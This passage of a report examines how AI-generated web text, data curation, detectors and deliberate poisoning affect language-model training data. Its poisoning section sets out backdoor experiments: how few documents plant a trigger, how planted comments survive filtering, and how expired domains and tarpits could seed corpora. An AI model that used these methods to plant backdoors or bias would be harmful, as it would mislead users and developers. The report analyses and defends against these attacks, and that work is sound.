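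Some site owners have chatbots rewrite existing pages, which resembles the regeneration in *ForTIFAI*. Common Crawl often still has the earlier version of a page, but a developer who used only the newest snapshot would miss it.

None of the loops represents how people select and edit AI text before publishing it, or the variety of models that produce it. Different models' errors may partly cancel out. But if the models share tendencies, as the stories about Elias suggest, their errors are closer to the systematic shift in *Strong Model Collapse*.

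On this evidence, AI text is unlikely to make successive models steadily worse as long as developers keep their old human data and continue to add new human text. A more realistic danger is that models will learn less from each new batch of web text than they would from a fully human batch. In the regression example where half of each later batch is human data, the error still falls by two thirds over ten generations but ends up more than three times as high as with human data alone. Systematic errors could stop this improvement altogether. The calculations only assume a size for these errors, so it has to be measured on real web text.

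## What filtering removes, and what AI text in real corpora does

Developers discard most of the text they crawl, so only the text they keep matters. Ordinary curation isn't designed to remove AI text and probably raises its share of what remains. A good detector could remove most of the AI text. Few researchers have trained models on real web text to test whether the AI text in it makes the models worse, and their results conflict.

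### What each step of curation does

*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the few large pipelines that outsiders can examine in detail. FineWeb is an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. A smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps only pages that score well for educational value. The last column of the table is inferred from what each rule looks for, not measured.

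| Step | What it removes | Tokens left | Probable effect on the AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address filter | Sites on a blocklist of adult content | | Little |
| Text extraction | Menus and other boilerplate | | Little |
| Language identification | Pages that score below 0.65 for English | | Raises it |
| First quality rules | Repetitive or malformed text | 36 trillion | Raises it |
| Removal of duplicates | Near copies within one snapshot | 20 trillion | Raises it |
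| More quality rules | Pages with few full sentences or many repeated lines | 15 trillion | Raises it |
| Learned quality score (FineWeb-Edu only) | Pages that score below 3 out of 5 | 1.3 trillion | Unclear |

AI text usually appears as the main text of an ordinary commercial page, so it passes the first two steps. The language step then keeps English pages, where AI text is most common. Visokay and colleagues found it about twice as often on English-only pages as on pages with no English.

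The quality rules check a page's form. FineWeb drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These three rules removed about 22% of the tokens in a test on one snapshot. They catch keyword lists and leftover menus, but chatbot text tends to pass because it is mostly complete, punctuated sentences. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that even deliberately false pages can pass, because curation checks format rather than correctness. Some AI text will still fail, such as shop pages made up mostly of short bullet points.

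Developers still use rules of this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pipeline that cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion with a blocklist, an English filter and rules about length, symbols and repetition. None of those steps checks whether a machine wrote the page.

To find duplicates, FineWeb's software breaks every page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of 8. It treats two pages as copies if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. If the pages have a fraction s of their sequences in common, the probability of a match is

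1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This gives 77% for pages that share three quarters of their sequences, 5% for pages that share half, and less than 0.1% for pages that share 30%. The software keeps one copy of an agency story that fifty newspapers reprint, but it will probably keep all fifty versions if fifty sites have a chatbot reword the story.

Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. For one 2013 snapshot, a model trained on the remaining text did worse than a model trained on the deleted text, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot. As a result, a human-written page that stayed online for ten years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times, while a recent AI page can appear only a few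 times. This lowers the AI share of the whole corpus, even though removing duplicates probably raises it within each snapshot.

### Quality scores that favour machine prose

The last step is the most selective. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the ratings and ran it on all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92% of the tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored 37% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 33% for the same model trained on ordinary FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

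A filter trained on a language model's ratings may favour text that a language model wrote. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with three learned filters.

| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rewritten pages newly admitted |
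|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives 7% rather than 6% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large for a filter that normally lets through about 8% of tokens. The experiment can't separate the effect of encyclopedic style from the effect of machine wording, because the rewriting changed both.

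Some developers directly train their filters to prefer machine text. *GneissWeb* (2025) trained its filter on 200,000 examples of good text, of which a language model had written 190,000. DCLM, another widely used open pipeline, used model-generated instruction data as its good examples, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025).

The choice of topics works in the other direction. FineWeb-Edu's filter favours education and history over business, entertainment and travel, and AI text is much rarer on university sites than on commercial ones. The net effect depends on how often each kind of page survives:

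AI share after filtering = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × h)

Here p is the AI share before filtering, and a and h are the fractions of AI and human pages that survive it. If 24% of pages are AI text and the filter keeps 14% of AI pages and 8% of human ones, the AI share rises to 36%. If the two survival rates are swapped, it falls to 15%.

### What a detector could add

A developer who wants less AI text needs a step that detects it. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) proposes this as a defence. Suppose 24% of pages are AI text, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly discarding 1% of human pages. Out of every 1,000 pages, 24 AI pages and about 752 human pages remain, so AI text makes up 3.1% of the remaining pages. The next table shows how the result changes with detector quality.

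| AI pages caught | Human pages wrongly discarded | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 72% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 36% | 3% | 17.2% |
| 15% | 1% | 21.3% |

The third row uses the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text. The last two rows combine the shares of non-English AI text that Open Pangram and Binoculars detected with assumed false-alarm rates. A detector that is good enough for an English corpus could therefore miss most of the AI text in a corpus of other languages.

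The first row reflects the best recent results. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models a single document and asked who wrote it. On 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. The researchers excluded messy web text from the human set, including machine-translated spam and pages with AI summaries added later. A raw crawl contains plenty of both, so a developer should expect more mistakes.

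Cost is a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Desai and colleagues give prices of $27 per 1,000 documents for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram's commercial detector. At those rates, checking the 2.7 billion pages of one 2024 Common Crawl snapshot would cost about $73 million with GPT-6.1 Sol and about $1 billion with Pangram. Running the detector last would reduce the GPT-6.1 Sol cost to about $11 million per snapshot if 15% of pages survived the earlier rules, as in the *Olmo 3* pipeline. A developer could also train a small model to imitate a large detector, much as Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier to rate educational value. It scored 15 trillion tokens in only 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, although detecting AI text may need a larger model.

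Deleting every flagged page would also delete new information from pages where a person supplied the facts and a chatbot only wrote the sentences. Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a document's prose and who came up with its ideas. When a chatbot had written up a person's ideas, the leading closed models identified the source of the ideas correctly in at least 95% of cases. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 98% when a person had written up a model's ideas. A filter based on who supplied the ideas could keep much of the useful text that a filter based on wording would discard, but nobody appears to have tested one in pretraining.

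### Measuring contamination in a whole corpus

A developer who receives a dataset of unknown origin might first want to know how contaminated it is overall. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score for a whole corpus, which lets errors on individual documents average out. The score combines three measurements:

- lexical diversity, the number of different words relative to the total
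- the tail of rare word sequences, which should be thinner in AI text
- disagreement between three small language models about how predictable each document is, which tends to be lower for AI text

It then calculates how far the corpus lies from text known to predate chatbots:

d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

The vector f contains the three measurements, and μ contains their averages in the older text. The matrix Σ describes how much the measurements normally vary and how they vary together, so a deviation counts for more if it is rare in human text.

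The evidence so far comes from toy examples. In the main ranking test, the researchers built 36 corpora of 20 documents each by mixing a few clean sentences with repetitive templates they wrote themselves. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true share of contamination, but lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.97. Fluent chatbot text is harder to spot by its vocabulary than these crude templates are. In a separate test on 12 human and 12 generated documents, the combined score distinguished the output of a small instruction-tuned model from human text fairly well.

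The choice of threshold also matters, because some human writing is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold meant to give 5% false alarms flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic corpora. Calibrating the threshold on separate clean text reduced false alarms to between 4% and 7%. Most of these clean corpora were made from templates, so the rates may not hold for real documents.

Myakala and colleagues found no benefit from removing suspicious text. They fine-tuned a small model on data that was 70% contaminated and tested whether it could recall eight invented facts. It recalled seven or eight without any filtering, so filtering had little to improve. When they removed 75% of the data, they began deleting the facts too, and recall fell to five or six. The model had seen the facts so many times that contamination could hardly interfere, so this is a poor test of whether AI text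 does harm.

*Future of AI Models* (2025) looks for a trend over time by comparing the similarity of English Wikipedia articles in different years of Common Crawl. It assumes that AI text makes articles more alike, but changes in Wikipedia's templates and editing rules could have the same effect. Wikipedia is also a poor proxy for the small commercial sites where AI text is most common.

### Training on real web text

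*FineWeb*, a 2024 web report from Hugging Face, contains the largest direct comparison of models trained on different crawls. The team applied the same basic filtering and deduplication to each of 96 crawls, then trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each crawl, using 27 billion tokens per model. For each crawl, the team averaged the test scores from the last three checkpoints (saved versions) of both models.

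Some snapshots produced much worse models than others, and the team found no conclusive explanation. The most recent snapshots produced good models. To see whether these contained more AI text, the team counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The team concluded that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but said it wasn't clear whether this would hold for much larger training runs.

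This is good evidence against rapid damage at the levels of AI text found in early 2024. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues measured imply that AI text was then on about 7% of all pages and 10% of English-only pages, whereas by August 2026 it was on 23.6% and 32.8%. The comparison between snapshots also can't isolate the effect of AI text, because they differ in which sites the crawler visited and which topics were current. Those differences could have improved a newer snapshot enough to hide some harm.

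The training runs are also small, so they can rule out severe damage but could miss the kind of error floor predicted in *Strong Model Collapse*. With the corrected scaling-law constants, limited data still adds 0.32 to the loss of a model trained on 27 billion clean tokens. If AI text added a fixed 0.02, that would be a small difference among snapshots that already vary a lot. At 14 trillion tokens, limited data adds only 0.03, so the same 0.02 would matter far more.

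Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo used a better design, because they compared versions of the same corpus. They trained one model on FineWeb data that included AI text, one on the data with the AI text removed, and one on the data with some human text removed instead. They used a detector from UncovAI to classify pages as AI or human text. They report that AI text seemed to make the model worse, and that a model trained on less data, all of it human, did better.

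Their abstract gives no model sizes, token counts or scores, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Detectors often mistake formulaic human pages for AI text, so some of the improvement could have come from deleting those pages. A stronger control would delete human pages that match the flagged ones in topic, length and quality. Only a small fraction of the 96 snapshots in the 2024 release postdate ChatGPT, so unless the researchers used mostly recent snapshots, there was little AI text to remove, and a large improvement would be surprising.

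Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on crawls from 2025 or 2026. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on AI text, because the AI share of web pages has roughly tripled since the last snapshot in Hugging Face's comparison. Developers of leading models can run such tests privately.

### Bad text and machine text

Text doesn't need to come from a machine to damage a model. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers continued pretraining existing models on either junk or control posts from Twitter/X, then tested four abilities that the paper calls cognitive functions. The models trained on junk got worse, and the damage persisted after several attempts to repair it. The two sets were meant to differ in the kind of post, not in whether a person or a machine had written it.

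These experiments trained existing models further on concentrated junk, which is much harsher than including a little junk in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Standard curation would also drop most such posts for being too short. Even so, the result weakens the argument that data must get worse as the share of human text falls. A developer may gain more by removing bad pages of any origin than by removing competent AI text. However, filtering for quality won't preserve the rare words and styles that models tend to lose.

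Very large training runs may benefit from text that filters now discard. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that raw Common Crawl would eventually produce better models than filtered versions, because a model with enough compute can learn something even from poor pages. For some filters, this would happen at around 10^30 calculations, nearly two million times what Chinchilla's training required. The projection relies on crawls from before 2023, which contain little AI text, so it doesn't show that developers could safely leave today's AI text in. But it does suggest that strict filtering discards human pages that would be useful for training. A detector that wrongly discards 1% of human pages loses far less of this text than a quality score that removes 92% of the tokens.

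## Deliberate poisoning of training data

Unlike most publishers of AI text, people who poison training data intend to change a model. Some want to lower its general ability. Others want to change what it says on one subject or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Only a general loss of ability would put a ceiling on AI capability, and few experiments on language models have tested for one. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes attacks that degrade overall performance from backdoors that leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to work well otherwise, because a visibly broken model won't reach many users.

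### Lowering general ability

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, tested for a general loss directly. They pretrained pairs of language models with the same design, number of tokens and training schedule, one on clean text and one on text in which they had corrupted a share ε of the tokens. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text:

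Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1

The results fit a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where Δ is the damage, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as the poisoned share shrinks. Cutting the share tenfold cuts the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, but only tenfold if a is 1.

In simple theory, a small amount of poison raises the loss in proportion to ε², an exponent of 2. The loss is at its minimum at the best fit to clean data. Poison moves the model's parameters away from that minimum by a distance proportional to ε, and the loss rises with the square of the distance. Halder and his co-authors proved that the exponent must be a whole number, usually 2, if the training objective depends smoothly on ε. The exponents they found in their language models were not whole numbers.

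One proposed explanation is that useful information is often found in rare, extreme examples. A training procedure that limits the influence of these examples loses some of that information, while one that doesn't gives poison more influence. In a regression model simple enough to solve exactly, the best compromise makes damage scale with the share of poison raised to the power q/(q + 2) when the number of features grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data is far more plentiful than features. A lower q means that extreme examples are more common. With q = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33, so a tenfold smaller share of poison cuts the damage by a factor of about 4 in the first case and 21 in the second, rather than 100. It is still a hypothesis that this result extends to language models.

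In the language models, both C and a rose with model size. A higher C means more damage at a given share of poisoned data, but a higher a means the damage falls faster as that share shrinks. The fit therefore doesn't show that larger models are harmed more when the share is very small.

Halder and colleagues had to poison a larger share of the training data than backdoor studies do. Poisoning a real corpus at that rate would take an enormous amount of work. Even 0.1% of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens is 15 billion tokens, or about nine million documents of 1,680 tokens each.

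### Backdoors and the number of documents

Creating a backdoor takes far less poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on either half or twice as many. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever it met a trigger phrase. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

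The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet they worked about equally well on both.

Souly and colleagues found the same result in a second experiment, in which they resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the attack.

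The number of poisoned documents a backdoor needs determines how much work an attacker must do. If a backdoor needed 0.1% of the data, the share assumed in some earlier experiments, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents in the largest model's corpus and more in every larger one. If it needs 250, the work stays the same as the corpus grows, and a larger corpus includes more sources where an attacker could plant them.

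A backdoor doesn't imply a general loss of ability. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so billions of clean tokens do little to counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. For the same reason, the model learns little about ordinary text from those documents. To make a model worse at grammar or arithmetic, an attacker would have to outweigh all the clean text from which it learns them, so the poisoned share of the training data matters. In the simple regression example from *Strong Model Collapse*, a poisoned share of 0.00016% would produce a squared error less than three trillionths of that of a model trained only on poisoned data.

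The poisoned models wrote normally without the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned data and another on clean data, and the two did about equally well on standard benchmarks.

It is unclear whether the constant count holds for larger datasets or more complex behaviours. The largest model tested was trained on 260 billion tokens, and FineWeb is nearly 60 times larger than that. Anthropic also cautions in its summary that producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and that backdoors making a model write insecure code or bypass its safety training proved harder to plant in earlier work.

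### Changing what a model says on one subject

Medical misinformation is more worrying because the harm doesn't depend on a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training corpus, by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with false medical claims. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data is clean.

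Artists can use a tool called Nightshade, which has a similarly narrow effect on image generators and doesn't work on text. *Nightshade* (2023) describes attacks that corrupt what a model draws for a particular prompt, and presents them as a way to push developers towards licensing images. According to the summary by Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt one prompt in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. Zhang and colleagues also cite later work in which such protections weakened once developers adapted their training or simply enlarged the images first.

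In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models favour one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens came from text praising the chosen company. They then checked whether a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

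The poison clearly shifted the models' preferences, by roughly the same amount at every size. The largest model had seen 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, because the researchers fixed the poisoned share of the training data rather than the amount. The constant-count rule may therefore not hold for subjects that also have plenty of clean text in the training data, although the shift could also have been near its maximum in every model. Instruction tuning on clean examples removed much of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

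The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Because few people read the sites, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, suggested in early 2025 that the operators were targeting AI models. That March, the news-rating company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. In August, researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* put the rate at about 5% across four chatbots. They blamed gaps in reliable coverage of obscure subjects rather than successful manipulation of the models.

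These figures don't show whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them by live search. Several chatbots in NewsGuard's tests linked to the network's own articles, so search probably supplied at least some of the claims, though the models could also have learned them in training. Asking the same models the same questions with search switched off would help to separate the two. The remedy depends on the source, because an operator can block a website from search within hours but can't easily remove what a model has learned. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that for medical AI systems that fetch documents, malicious instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Repeating propaganda about Ukraine doesn't make a chatbot worse at writing code, whether the propaganda came from training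 or search.

### How much poison reaches training data

In these experiments, researchers put the poison straight into the training data, but a real attacker would first have to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied datasets that are lists of web addresses rather than stored files. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later users downloaded. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets.

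The researchers altered 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M, without poisoning any public dataset. An image-recognition model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts. The effect was again targeted, and the paper notes that large models cope very well with random errors in their training labels. The researchers also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

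Text in a general web crawl is harder to target, because the attacker can't know which pages will survive curation. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of success for comments posted on other people's websites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages they sampled. When they replaced existing comments with their own in stored copies of those pages, 71.9% of the planted text survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives odds of 0.13%.

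At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try about 190,000. Automated posting could manage this, but the estimate is probably too low. It assumes that every site with comments would accept one from a stranger, and the test used stored pages, so no moderator or spam filter could delete anything. Graf and colleagues also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl would be more documents than Wikipedia contributes to a typical corpus, but to reach that many, an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page, or about 90 million in a snapshot of 2.7 billion.

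People have actually planted very little by comparison. Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of anti-AI tools whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit. Some of the tools are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies website owners with text and code containing deliberate errors to feed to crawlers. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three sites, all run by the tools' own developers. Of these, 495 came from a tarpit called Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

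If a snapshot holds 2.7 billion pages and 58% of them have enough text to use (the share Visokay and colleagues kept), each crawl contains about 1.6 billion usable pages. The 564 documents are then about one in 17 million of the usable pages across the six crawls. The true number of such documents is higher, because Zhang and colleagues could find only deployments they knew about. They also left out 4,353 documents from two sites run by the developer of the tarpit Iocaine, because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed them. Even with the Iocaine pages, the share is about one in two million.

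Poisoned documents can create a backdoor even when they are a small share of the training data. But the 250 documents in the controlled experiment all taught the same response to the same trigger, while most of the 564 are aimless text from a tarpit, which is designed to use up a crawler's time. When the researchers ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses left to visit after 1,500 requests, whereas a crawl of an ordinary site of similar design ended after 395 requests. A tarpit therefore makes data collection more expensive, but it has little effect on the data unless its pages get through curation.

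Zhang and colleagues ran the material through rebuilt versions of three public curation pipelines. The table shows the share of documents that survived.

| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages from Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

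Poison Fountain text passed two pipelines at a higher rate than ordinary pages, partly because it is in English. Most of the ordinary pages aren't, so they fail the language filter. The blogger's tarpit did best, with 69.1% of its archived pages passing FineWeb's rules and 63.6% passing C4's.

Two 2025 web crawls captured 36 pages of nonsense from Nepenthes. Researchers scanned more than 443 million documents from those crawls in FineWeb, a finished training corpus, and found one of the 36 pages, which is too little text to change a model.

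Code is more vulnerable to poisoning. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code samples that the researchers checked by hand had defects such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of its code passed StarCoder2, a public curation pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. StarCoder2 takes code from public repositories rather than web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poison to a repository. At least one tool already does this automatically. Enough poisoned code could in principle make models worse at programming, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the output. Developers can also test code by running it, which isn't possible with most prose.

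Few people seem to be trying to poison training data. Only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that researchers identified on Reddit involved data poisoning, and Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the forum devoted to it. But Reddit posts wouldn't reveal poisoning by governments and criminals, who have more resources. Common Crawl also provides only partial evidence, because the companies that build leading models don't publish what their own crawlers collect.

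### Defences and their limits

A dataset's publisher can store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The publishers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such checks after the researchers contacted them. But files often change for innocent reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images differed from the originals, with no sign of an attack, and a strict check would have rejected them all. A hash also can't detect poisoning that happened before the publisher first saw the page. For datasets built from Wikipedia, the researchers suggest copying articles in random order, or waiting until editors have had time to undo malicious changes.

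Ordinary quality filters offer little protection against fluent errors. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoned data from three published attacks, and it passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean originals. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave Poison Fountain text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb pages. The researchers suggest checking facts, running code, and blocking publicly disclosed poisoning sites. A blocklist would have stopped all three sites they found, but it can't stop sites that haven't been disclosed.

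Checking facts works best in subjects where someone has already compiled them, and few subjects have a database as thorough as medicine's. Alber and colleagues checked medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical terms. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless.

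An imperfect filter can still stop a backdoor. Suppose 250 poisoned pages sit among 1.6 billion, and a filter catches 70% of the poisoned pages but wrongly deletes 1% of the clean ones. That leaves 75 poisoned pages, fewer than the 100 that failed in the controlled experiment. The filter also deletes 16 million clean pages, but the developer loses only 1% of the text. An attacker can respond by planting more pages or using a kind of poison that the filter's designers didn't expect.

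Developers can also weaken the effects of poison after a model has learned from it. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. One earlier study found that a gibberish backdoor survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors last longer in larger models, though its researchers had not planted them during pretraining. Graf and colleagues found that a planted preference between companies faded faster in larger models, but ordinary examples may correct such a preference more easily than a response to a secret trigger.

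Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. This helps only if defenders look, and with a backdoor they may not know what to look for. A general decline in ability is easier to notice, because developers already measure loss on clean text and run benchmarks during training. A team that trains small trial models on each new crawl, as Hugging Face did, could also discard a crawl that gave poor results. A decline too small for those trials to detect could still get through, but an attacker would have to plant millions of documents to cause even that.

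## How much human text is left

The largest training runs already use a substantial share of the human text on the public web, but developers haven't run out. The most widely cited estimate implies that search engines can reach about 100 trillion tokens of text good enough for training. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, some of them machine-generated. Developers can get more from this supply by training on the same text several times. If they still ran short, models would improve more slowly rather than get worse.

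### Counting the text on the web

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published the standard estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Nobody has counted the web directly, so Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. From Common Crawl they took an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, and they assumed 4 bytes per token:

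250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Simulations that varied every input over its plausible range gave a median of 510 trillion tokens. The uncertainty is large, mainly because Google's index might hold anything from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion pages.

| Stock of text | Median, trillion tokens | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
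| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

The researchers estimated the figure for the whole web differently. They used platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of internet users in each other year, and added up the yearly totals.

Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues judged from two filtering experiments that developers could train on 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. They also thought that training on the same text more than once could multiply the effective supply by three to five. Multiplying 510 trillion tokens by the geometric means of these two ranges, 0.2 and 3.9, gives about 400 trillion, which matches the paper. Epoch's summary rounds the "effective stock" to 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100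 to 1,000 trillion.

The estimate of 300 trillion tokens includes an allowance for repetition. Without it, the same calculation gives about 100 trillion different tokens. People often misquote the larger figure as the amount of text on the web.

New writing adds to the stock slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute that developers spend on pretraining grows fourfold. At 3%, the usable stock would gain about 3 trillion tokens a year, some of them now AI-generated. If developers increase model size and training tokens equally, four times the compute requires twice the tokens.

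### When training would use it up

Epoch's forecast compares the effective stock with the size of the largest training sets. By "fully utilized", the researchers mean that one training run would use a dataset as large as the whole stock. They combined two projections of demand with equal weight:

- Training sets for notable language models had grown about 2.4 times a year. Starting from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, that rate gives about 330 trillion in 2028.
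- The other projection started from the compute that developers would be able to afford. With compute C and 20 tokens per parameter, the best dataset size is √(20C/6).

The median date was 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. A training run at that point would use about 5 × 10^28 calculations, a thousand times Epoch's estimate for the largest models when the forecast was made. The date comes earlier if developers train smaller models on more text. It would be 2027 at five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, and 2025 at a hundred times.

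The forecast revised an earlier one from November 2022, *Will we run out of ML data?*, in which Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with a median date in 2024. They expected low-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050. They estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from curated sources, such as books and papers, and half from web pages. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could be better training data than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text multiplied it by another two to five.

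People kept repeating the old date after Epoch had begun to doubt it. In April 2024, a Stanford University report that included Epoch's projections led to headlines about text running out that year. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that the study's leader didn't expect companies to feel a real shortage until at least the end of the decade.

Villalobos and colleagues never forecast that AI progress would stop on any of these dates. In 2022 they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of colleagues. In 2024 they expected developers to find ways around the limit. Their estimate of the stock of human text is more than two years old, but papers published in 2025 and 2026 still cite it.

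### How much text recent models have used

The token counts of recent models provide a partial check on demand for training data. The table draws on *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The counts for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

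| Model | Released or described | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
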